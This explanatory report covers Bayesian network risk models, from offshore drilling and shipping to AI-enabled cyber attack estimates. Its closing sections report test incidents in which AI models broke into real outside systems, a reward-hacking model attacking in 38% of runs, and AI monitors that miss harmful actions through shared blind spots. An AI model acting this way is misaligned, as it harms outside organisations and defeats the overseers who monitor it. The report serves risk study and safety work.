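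The last barrier rarely faces a real demand, but the plants can test it. Testing each barrier separately does not reveal shared failures, and accounting for these is a main reason to build a network. Testing the second and third barriers on the same day, without repairing one before trying the other, can reveal them. If the barriers are independent, both should fail in about 2 of 1,000 such tests. If both fail in 20, the accident frequency is ten times the original estimate, even if each barrier fails as often as expected on its own.

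Scoring rules let us compare forecasts. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a lower total is better. Suppose a valve fails in 8 of 200 tests. A forecaster who gave each failure a probability of 0.01 scores 38.8, and one who gave it 0.05 scores 33.8. The difference of 5 means the record is about 140 times as probable under the second forecast. For the two accident forecasts above, the scores after 1,000 quiet plant-years would be 0.10 and 0.01, a difference too small to matter.

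Rae and colleagues found only a few studies that compare estimates with outcomes, and these typically cover fairly frequent failures in parts of a system. Their examples are reliability updates by the US nuclear regulator and NASA's risk assessment of the space shuttle. The nuclear studies use the observed failures as inputs to later risk calculations, so Rae and colleagues do not count them as independent evidence that those calculations are accurate.

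Researchers can also test the physical models that supply a network's probabilities. *Jack Rabbit III*, from the atmospheric dispersion modelling committee ADMLC, describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 groups simulated releases of pressurised ammonia. They compared 27 sets of results with measurements from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. The exercise tested one of the calculations on which the ASSURANCE teams had disagreed, but it did not test estimates of how often a tank or a loading arm fails.

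Testing whether a network ranks risks correctly takes less data than testing the frequencies it predicts. Suppose a network ranks 1,000 ships by risk and 20 of them have serious incidents the next year. By chance, about four of the 20 would be in the riskiest fifth. If ten were, the ranking would almost certainly contain real information, since chance alone would put ten or more there only about once in 400 tries. The network's probabilities could still be a hundred times too high, even if its ranking was good. An inspector who wanted to know whether the network was worth its cost would also have to rank the ships by something simple, such as age, and see whether that worked just as well.

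## Use in industry compared with research

Most of the Bayesian networks described so far come from universities and research institutes, and companies have been slower to use them. In *Evaluation of Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment of Major Hazards*, Unnikrishnan (2016) found that the method was common in computer science and medicine but rare in the oil and gas industry. In *Quantified Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, Ahmed (2017), a safety assessor at the Sellafield nuclear site, called it an emerging technique for chemical plants.

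### Publication counts

The number of articles on Bayesian networks for chemical plants rose sharply after 2012 and was highest in 2018, the last year that Zerrouki and colleagues covered. Of their 160 articles, 70 had authors in Canada, and a single group at Memorial University of Newfoundland produced more than 86% of those, or over a third of all the articles. Delft University of Technology produced 26 and the Australian Maritime College about 21. The three institutions could account for up to two-thirds of the articles, though some may be counted more than once.

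Article counts measure the output of a few research groups rather than the number of plants that use the method. Zerrouki and colleagues sorted the articles by year, journal, application, network type and country, but not by whether they used data from a working plant.

A newer review, *Occupational and Process Risk Assessment Methodologies in Offshore Oil Production* (Kalmanbay, Issatayeva and colleagues, 2026), covers 39 studies selected from 314 records from 2000 to 2025. According to its list, 16 of the 39 use Bayesian networks, including 10 of the 20 published since 2018. The list describes only one of the 16 as using operational data, although such short descriptions may omit some cases. Kalmanbay and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks dominate recent research but are hard to run in real operations. They searched one database and warn that they may have missed papers in others,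 including OnePetro, where many oil company engineers publish.

Some researchers do get company data. Sattari, Kurian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques to Analyze Incident Reports*, obtained 31,851 reports from an oil and gas company in Alberta. Only 8,199, about a quarter, had a completed analysis of root causes. The researchers classified 820 of these by hand and the rest with a machine-learning program, then fed the results into a network. Weaknesses in equipment integrity, management review and hazard identification had the strongest links to the total number of incidents. The study used the company's records, but it does not show that the company runs its plants with a network.

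### Trials and commercial projects at DNV

The best evidence on commercial use comes from Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the Norwegian classification society, which also sells risk analyses. Næss and Hanea (2013), in *Bayesian Networks in DNV*, searched the company for people who had worked with Bayesian networks. DNV had risk specialists in more than 100 countries, but they found only about 20 such people, 12 of whom took part in their survey. An earlier DNV research project had concluded that Bayesian networks were the future of risk analysis, but the company's risk services still rarely used them.

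| Application | Purpose of the network | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Project risk, about 1995–2005 | Support decisions in several projects | Commercial use, later dropped |
| North Sea platform, 1999 | Compare measures against explosions | One study for the oil company Elf |
| Ship navigation, 2005–2006 | Compare safety measures for ships | Studies for the IMO |
| MARV, by 2013 | Estimate where and when pipelines might fail | Completed projects for two oil companies |
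| SOUL, from 2012 | Update the probability of a blowout | Demonstration |

The Elf study shows how a network can help a client choose between safety measures. The platform's owner was considering better gas detection, changes to the ventilation and stronger blast walls, which could be combined in 40 ways. The analysts built a network with 61 uncertain variables, then added the decisions and their costs. They were unsure how to model ignition, so they included more than one approach and gave each a probability. The model identified the most cost-effective combinations, but the analysis was simplified, covered only one event and left out jet fires.

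Engineers can check pipeline models more easily than blowout models, because they can inspect a pipe from the inside. Næss and Hanea report that inspection data supported the MARV results for one of the two oil companies, though they give no figures.

SOUL was DNV's attempt at a risk estimate that a rig's manager could update from day to day. Bolsover and Falck, in *Real-time risk assessment and decision support using Bayesian networks*, explain the principle with a mud engineer who is competent with a probability of 0.8. A competent engineer fails to respond properly to a kick with a probability of about 0.001, and the average over all engineers is about 0.0018. After one such failure, the probability that the engineer is competent falls to

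0.8 × 0.001 / 0.0018 = 0.44

Audits work the same way in SOUL. The arrow runs from the crew's competence to the audit result, because a bad audit does not cause a blowout. When the manager enters a poor result, the estimate of competence falls, which raises the probability of a blowout.

In the demonstration, a manager learns that an inexperienced mud engineer has joined the crew, and the probability of a blowout on the next well rises by about 2%. Poor audits of recruitment, contractor management and training raise it much more, because they cast doubt on many people at once. Then part of the blowout preventer fails a test, and the probability rises to a level that Bolsover and Falck call intolerable. The network recalculates in a fraction of a second, but the accuracy of the 2% figure depends on the network's probability tables.

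Gerbec and Kontić tried a Bayesian network on a smaller operation, unloading methanol from a tanker at the port of Koper in Slovenia. They used it to choose performance indicators for the terminal and found the approach suitable for industry, provided analysts set the probabilities in a transparent and trustworthy way.

None of these cases shows a plant or rig using a Bayesian network in its daily work, though some companies may do so without publishing it. Even IWRAP, the ship collision program, takes its default probabilities mainly from accident records rather than from a network.

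### Event trees and fault trees for US drilling

The US offshore regulator, BSEE, chose fault trees and event trees, which are older than Bayesian networks. In 2016 it signed a five-year agreement with NASA to find out whether probabilistic risk assessment could help with deeper wells, high pressures and new technology (Morris, 2018, *BSEE-NASA Probabilistic Risk Assessment Study*). NASA already used the method for human spaceflight. The draft offshore guide covers fault trees, event trees and simulation as its modelling techniques, according to Cross (2018) in *NASA PRA Procedures Guide*.

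NASA and BSEE's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2017) uses event trees that start from events such as a kick, and fault trees that break down each failure that could follow. It adds data on common-cause failures and human error, and uses figures from other facilities when a rig has too few of its own.

An illustrative ranking of accident scenarios includes:

| What fails after a kick | Frequency in the example |
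|---|---|
| The blind shear ram does not close | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The crew does not recognise the kick and act | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both control pods fail from a shared cause | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A pipe joint lies where the ram has to cut | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

These numbers do not describe a real rig. But the trees include a shared failure of the control pods and a ram that meets a pipe joint, while in Khakzad Rostami's drilling network the preventer's parts fail independently. An analyst who thinks of such failures can represent them in either a tree or a network.

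NASA finished its *Deepwater Drillship Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* for BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, in April 2021. BSEE's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Study* still describes the PRA guide as a draft and the method as a potential tool. The guide is not policy, and companies do not have to follow it. Detailed risk analysis has therefore been slow to become routine in US waters, even when it uses familiar diagrams.

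### Formal safety assessment at the IMO

The IMO uses formal safety assessment to decide whether a new rule is worthwhile. Analysts identify hazards, estimate the risk, and compare the cost of each possible measure with the risk it would remove. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the procedure partly to the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. According to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the United Kingdom proposed the procedure in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines in 2002 and has revised them several times since.

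The 2002 version of IMO's *Guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA)* illustrates the analysis with a "risk contribution tree" and has an appendix on techniques, but FSA itself is a procedure. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed adding a paragraph to correct the misunderstanding that FSA is a technique.

In 2005, Norway submitted a study of navigation on large passenger ships, for which DNV had built a Bayesian network. The analysts chose a network because cruise ships had had few accidents. They used accident statistics only for rough calibration, arguing that a type of accident can happen even if no database contains one. A second study extended the network to other ships to assess electronic charts.

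The size of the probabilities matters in this procedure. Suppose a chart system costs $50,000 per ship and a network predicts that it will prevent 0.02 deaths over the ship's life. The cost is then $2.5 million per death prevented. If the network has overestimated accidents threefold, the true cost is $7.5 million, and a system that looked worthwhile may not be.

### Reasons for slow adoption

Næss and Hanea asked their respondents why DNV did not use Bayesian networks more. All of them had some experience with Bayesian methods, so their answers were informed but do not explain why other analysts had never tried these methods.

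Lack of data is a common explanation. NASA and BSEE give it as the main reason oil companies use simple versions of quantitative methods, which often leave out common-cause failures and human error. This explains why companies avoid detailed analysis of causes, but not why they would prefer a fault tree to a Bayesian network, since a detailed fault tree needs much of the same data. The Alberta records suggest that a company can have plenty of reports and still lack the information an analyst needs.

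Filling in the probability tables is a more specific obstacle. Some variables in the Elf network had 13 states. A node with 13 states needs 2,028 separate probabilities if it has two parents with 13 states each. But the analysts took many of their figures from weather records and computer simulations, and finished the model in several weeks. SOUL has about 150 nodes and 150 arrows, an average of one parent per node, which keeps most tables small. The work therefore seems manageable for one type of accident. A complete analysis of a platform covers many types, and Næss and Hanea were unsure whether a network for all of them would be worth the investment.

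Consultants can also adapt their large stock of old models for the next client, but they would have to build Bayesian networks almost from scratch. This would slow adoption even if networks gave better results.

Access to software is a weaker explanation, because one of the programs DNV used was free. Skills were scarcer, as few DNV employees had any training in Bayesian statistics and the survey found no users in Asia. Clients also had to understand the models. DNV stopped using networks with decision nodes for project risk partly because neither analysts nor customers were familiar with them. This decision is stronger evidence than an opinion in a survey, because the company had already paid to develop the service.

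Regulation seems to affect the use of Bayesian networks more by shaping what clients want than by banning the method. The IMO accepted studies based on networks. British law requires a plant's operator to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and Ahmed presents networks as one way to support the calculation. But many clients are used to a single figure that they can compare with an acceptance limit. Næss and Hanea point out that a client who needs an analysis only to comply with the rules has little reason to pay for a fuller model. Kalmanbay and colleagues describe offshore risk assessment as traditionally driven by compliance.

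Cost has held back conventional analysis as well. Pasman and Rogers (2013), in *Bayesian networks make LOPA more effective, QRA more transparent and flexible*, write that companies treat quantitative risk analysis as a last resort because it takes so much time and money. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is more popular. It takes one accident scenario at a time and multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each barrier. With one disturbance in ten years and two barriers that each fail one time in a hundred, the result is

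0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

Pasman and Rogers want to improve such calculations with networks, which can replace each fixed value with a distribution. Suppose both barriers fail with a probability of 0.001 if maintenance is good and 0.019 if it is poor, and that the two are equally likely. Each barrier still fails one time in a hundred on average, but the accident frequency is now 1.8 in 100,000 a year. A plant with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would pass with the simple calculation and fail with the network. However, the engineer must be able to defend the 0.019, because the difference between the two results depends on how much poor maintenance raises the probability of failure.

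The lack of outcome tests makes such extra work hard to sell, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also buy conventional analyses that have not passed such tests. A company that already has a method needs a reason to switch, and Næss and Hanea admit that DNV did not clearly know where networks had a commercial advantage. They suggested rebuilding some existing analyses as networks and comparing the two. If both versions led to the same decision, such as building the same blast wall, the client would have gained little from the network.

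### Reasons to keep the bow-tie

Companies may also have good reasons to keep their diagrams. A bow-tie shows each barrier on a path from a cause to a consequence, so a manager can make someone responsible for each barrier and ask that person whether it works. Næss and Hanea note that when analysts turn the diagram into a network, arrows from shared causes cross those paths and make them harder to follow. Khakzad Rostami also grants that bow-ties are transparent and easy to communicate.

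In the SOUL demonstration, somebody has to repair a blowout preventer valve that fails a test, but it is less obvious who should act, and on what, if a poor training audit raises the blowout probability through a dozen nodes.

Many decisions do not need a detailed model. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, accept that a semi-quantitative analysis is often sufficient and reserve full calculations for more complex or problematic cases. An operator with two clearly separate barriers and a large safety margin would learn little from a Bayesian network.

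Bayesian networks can also work alongside conventional risk models. The first version of SOUL hid the network from the user behind buttons and sliders. Næss and Hanea suggested starting with small networks for poorly known inputs to a conventional analysis, such as the probability of a blowout or a ship collision. Engineers could keep their usual diagrams and check each small network separately.

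Operators can monitor barriers in real time without a Bayesian network. Kalmanbay and colleagues describe a 2023 system for offshore drilling units that tracks the condition of each barrier on a bow-tie, so that crews can plan maintenance before a barrier fails. They think most risk assessments lack this kind of link to daily work, and they call for tests of dynamic Bayesian networks under real field conditions. A useful trial would compare how quickly crews find and repair weak barriers on rigs that have only the bow-tie display and on rigs that have the same display supported by a Bayesian network.

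## Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyber attacks

AI developers usually judge how dangerous a model is by testing what it can do. They add safeguards if it passes a certain level, for example by finding unknown software flaws on its own. These tests do not measure how much damage attackers would do with the model, so two groups have proposed using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk. The French nonprofit SaferAI estimates the yearly damage from nine types of attack. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to calculate whether AI has raised cyber risk above an agreed threshold.

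Cyber attacks are far more common than blowouts or tank fires, but the data on them is incomplete because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

### SaferAI's ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Each has the same basic formula:

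damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They divide each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. The same calculation gives the probability of the worst path through an event tree, where every barrier fails.

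The first estimate, the baseline, assumes that AI gives attackers no significant help. Murray and colleagues publish the full baseline for ransomware attacks in which groups of about ten criminals steal and encrypt the data of a company with 75 to 250 employees and demand payment.

- **Attackers: 10.** The estimate starts from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues assume that 200 of them are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left break in the way the scenario describes. The plausible range is 1 to 40.
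- **Attempts: 200 a year for each group.** Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, although the model's own figure is 6.4%. With 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625.
- **Probability of success: 0.064.** This is the product of nine steps with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9.
- **Damage: $815,000 per success.** About 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. Recovery costs another $650,000.

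With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

About $20 million of this is ransom. Murray and colleagues scaled that up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. The comparison is a useful check on the total but not on the separate factors, because errors would cancel if, for example, the model had twice the real number of attackers and half the true success rate.

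### From test scores to damage

To represent AI capabilities in the model, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Each benchmark has a node in the Bayesian network, and the node's state is the hardest task on that benchmark that the AI can solve. Arrows lead from these nodes to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the other factors.

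The method for turning a test score into a network state is somewhat ad hoc. The best AI system with published BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the network treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

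There are no data on how solving a given puzzle changes the success rate of real attacks, so experts have to estimate it. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each specialist gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, using a two-round version of the Delphi method. Each had to make 50 of these estimates, one for each of five levels of AI ability on ten factors. Because this was so much work, the specialists covered only the ransomware scenario. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts to produce estimates for all nine scenarios.

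A computer fits a beta distribution to each answer, or a stretched beta distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. It then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each repetition takes all its values from a single expert, which preserves any correlation between the experts' answers about different factors. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with 100 attempts each, and another expects 100 attackers with 1,000 attempts each. Drawing both values from the same expert gives an average of 50,500 total attempts, while choosing an expert at random for each value would give 30,250.

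With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the ransomware scenario is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. Next to the baseline of $102 million, this looks as if AI made no difference. But the baseline is a simple product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Multiplying the most likely values in every case gives a fairer comparison:

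| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.141 |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

By this measure, AI increases the damage by a factor of about 2.5, mainly because more attacks succeed. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

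### Human and simulated experts

The human experts expected AI to make a much bigger difference than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in the total. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are all half the other group's, its total is an eighth as large.

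The human experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about whether AI would bring in new attackers. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. One operation, for example, had asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could work without an established operation by using old, publicly available ransomware code. But victims may not take a threat from an unknown group seriously.

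In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce the damage. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, which has nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The formula for the mean of the stretched beta distribution is

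mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the low estimate, best guess and high estimate are 1, 10 and 40 attackers, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the range to 8–12 lowers the mean to 10 and the expected damage by about a quarter, even though the best guess is still 10.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score set the level of AI ability in October 2025, and the same model then estimated how much damage an AI at that level would cause. One human specialist reviewed its estimates for implausible values.

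Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are limited evidence. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), yet the phishing scenario, which depends on it, showed the largest increase from the AI of October 2025. They also think the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. In the argument over new attackers, for example, a critic can change the number of attackers because it is a separate factor.

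### The Berkeley threshold and phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits that AI companies have set for themselves. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and have no clear baseline. A few include numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, counts it as critical if an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure falls tenfold.

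Jackson and colleagues propose a sample threshold of their own, which AI would cross if it changed attackers' methods so much that defenders couldn't keep up, or if it shifted the threat rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this wording has some of the same faults, and rely on the network to make the threshold measurable. An analyst would break the threshold down into variables that lead to a final node, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. The analyst would then enter new test results and reports of attacks as evidence.

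Their case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. The example network has nodes for how well AI writes and how well email filters work, among others, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues collected evidence that could inform such nodes:

| Variable | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing the messages are | 54% of targets clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, against 12% for ordinary phishing | The rate may differ in other workplaces |
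| How well defenders detect them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages, with no false alarms | Many companies have weaker filters |
| How many attacks there are | Recorded attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025 | The rise began before language models were widely used |

They do not combine this evidence into a probability or conclude whether AI has crossed the threshold. The network is only an illustration, and they note that there is no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities.

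A simple calculation shows why the network should include defences. If a filter misses 2.75% of phishing messages and people click on 54% of those that get through, about 1.5% of all messages succeed. At the ordinary click rate of 12%, about 0.33% would. More convincing messages therefore make phishing 4.5 times as effective. A fall in the filter's detection rate from 97% to 88% would have the same effect, but testing only how well AI writes would miss it.

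Jackson and colleagues list other limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. The network would also need constant maintenance. Even with accurate probabilities, it could not show how much risk is intolerable, which they consider a question for society.

Jackson and colleagues cite two precedents: Khakzad's networks for fires spreading through industrial plants, and the ship-grounding network by Vojković and colleagues. These show that engineers can build a network with little accident data, but neither study compared its forecasts with later accidents. For validation, Jackson and colleagues suggest adapting Pitchforth and Mengersen's seven kinds of test. For example, analysts could check whether a network would have predicted known AI-enabled attacks from earlier data. This would be hard to do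 fairly because the analysts already know what happened.

### Independence between the steps

Researchers from both groups later held a workshop with 22 experts and compared the two approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). SaferAI models particular attacks in detail and estimates the damage. It leaves out how defenders might respond to AI, partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. The Berkeley network covers the wider system, including defences, and is meant to support decisions such as pausing a model's release.

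According to the workshop paper, most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But the number of possible dependences grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten, and estimating them all could add more uncertainty than it removes.

SaferAI's network partly deals with this, because a benchmark node is a shared cause of several steps. In the published results, however, Murray and colleagues set each benchmark to a known state. The network then multiplies the steps' probabilities and gives the same answer as an event tree with the same inputs, just as the propane network matched its fault tree. Unlike the propane network, it also can't be used to reason backwards. Murray and colleagues note that it can't calculate how likely one step is to succeed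 given that another has.

The shared node would matter if nobody knew how capable the attackers' AI was. Suppose the AI is equally likely to give no help or to be able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The table above puts the damage in those two cases at $104 million and $590 million, so the expected damage is $347 million. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get $281 million, about a fifth too low.

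### Partial coverage and missing outcomes

Nine scenarios cannot cover every kind of cyber attack. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the total risk. A company can use a lower bound to choose between safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe to release. The estimated total may not even be a lower bound. If the scenarios cover half of the real damage but overestimate that half threefold, their total is 50% too high.

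A wide range also makes thresholds harder to apply. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' range for October 2025 would extend far above and below it. Besides setting the limit, the regulator would have to decide how much probability of exceeding it is acceptable.

The catastrophes that these models are meant to anticipate have not happened, so nobody can compare forecasts with outcomes. The workshop paper suggests some substitutes:

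- **Sensitivity analysis.** This shows which inputs most need accurate estimates.
- **Stable rankings.** Analysts can check whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers.
- **Tests of separate parts.** In an "uplift study", some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, and researchers compare the results with the model's estimate.
- **A record of assumptions.** Analysts note the evidence behind each number, so that they can tell when new information has overtaken it.

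The first two, like the axioms in maritime studies, only test the model against itself. Uplift studies produce new evidence, but they may need to be large. In the ransomware scenario, the probability of succeeding at one step rises from 0.50 to 0.61 with the AI of October 2025. Researchers would need about 300 people with AI and 300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The participants would also have to resemble professional criminals, because novices may gain more or less from AI than professionals do.

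Some participants doubted that detailed models are worthwhile with such poor data, because the models may look more accurate than they are. One response is to build several simpler models and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which may be enough for a decision. Matching results mean little, however, if the models share their inputs, as the maritime networks that borrowed the same probabilities did. Two models that both rely on Cybench and Claude's estimates would have many inputs in common.

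Participants also questioned whether anyone had the resources to keep such models up to date. They generally agreed that analysts should revise them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, not only on fixed dates. Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The BountyBench results were already out of date when Murray and colleagues used them, and they say this probably led them to underestimate the effect of AI.

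AI has become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the last column of the ransomware table is probably a better guide to the present than the middle one. That column is also the highest level of AI capability the model can represent, because the benchmark nodes have no state above solving the hardest tasks. The network will estimate the same damage for any more capable AI.

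## Near misses, shared failures and updating in frontier AI

Engineers wanted to use Bayesian networks to learn from near misses, represent shared causes of failure and revise old estimates. All three require data, and AI developers and government testers began to publish some in 2026.

### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

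| Model | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security company's database | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | 4 |
| Internal research model | Entered an outside system, but stopped after recognising that its surroundings were real | 1 |
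| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after failing to abandon a task that had become impossible | 1 |

The incidents caused real but limited harm, so an analyst could treat them as precursors of something worse. To estimate a failure rate from them, the analyst needs to know how many runs could have gone wrong in the same way, and the published counts differ widely.

| Source of the count | Harmful runs | All runs or transcripts | Rate |
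|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including training and many other tests | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| A British government test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

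A Bayesian network needs a failure rate per demand on a barrier, which none of these rates provides. Here, a demand would be a run in which the model has been told to attack something, can reach real systems and cannot finish the task within its limits. Anthropic does not say how many such runs there were. The rates also go out of date when testers fix the problem. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of the tests.

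### Who reports

Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records, and its first search missed the one involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that never reviews its records will appear to have had fewer incidents than one that does.

UK AISI has also described a near miss in which a model, given a misconfigured and impossible test, tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

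Laws may add to the record of incidents. According to Jackson and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. But a duty to report serious events can leave out most near misses, and even the European count of industrial accidents includes fewer near misses than major accidents. Participants in their workshop wanted a trusted third party to collect reports, and pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. Some also wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk before they have fixed it. If such a system succeeds, reports will rise even when the models are no more dangerous, as they did for fires on US offshore platforms.

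Developers keep separate records of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An analyst can use these cases to learn what attackers try, but not how many succeed unnoticed.

### Causes in common with a larger accident

A near miss is informative about a catastrophe only if the two share causes. Anthropic found that the models in the four incidents kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide their actions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about a model that secretly pursues its own goals, but stronger evidence about recklessness, where a model keeps working on a task even when this could cause harm.

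One possible cause of recklessness is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored. Anthropic tested this in a simplified simulation of another company's incident. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This experiment is better evidence for a causal arrow in a Bayesian network than most accident reports, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

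AI researchers can also replay an incident many times from a saved record, which nobody can do with a blowout. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
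| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This is a conditional probability table based on measurements, whereas offshore analysts usually have to fill in theirs from a workshop. It applies to one model in one situation, and Anthropic warns that edited replays may not reproduce the original conditions.

### Safeguards that fail together

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so an analyst should not count them as four independent failures of isolation.

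Safeguards can also share a weakness. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. A monitor and the model it watches may then have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. If they are independent, both miss 0.25%. If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss

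0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116

or about 1.2%, nearly five times as many. This is the beta-factor calculation for pairs of valves, but nobody has published a beta factor for AI monitors.

Anthropic came closest to a measurement when it checked whether safeguards that were not running during the tests would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
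|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for cyberattacks | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Check on each action before it runs | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| Later review of the records | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The last two safeguards missed different incidents, but this is only limited reassurance, because if each had missed one of the three at random, they would have missed different ones two times out of three. The filters' perfect score is also limited reassurance, since they react to the instructions for an attack exercise and would have stopped a harmless exercise too. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for escapes from test environments reliably catch all this behaviour, but it built them recently and tested them on incidents it already knew about.

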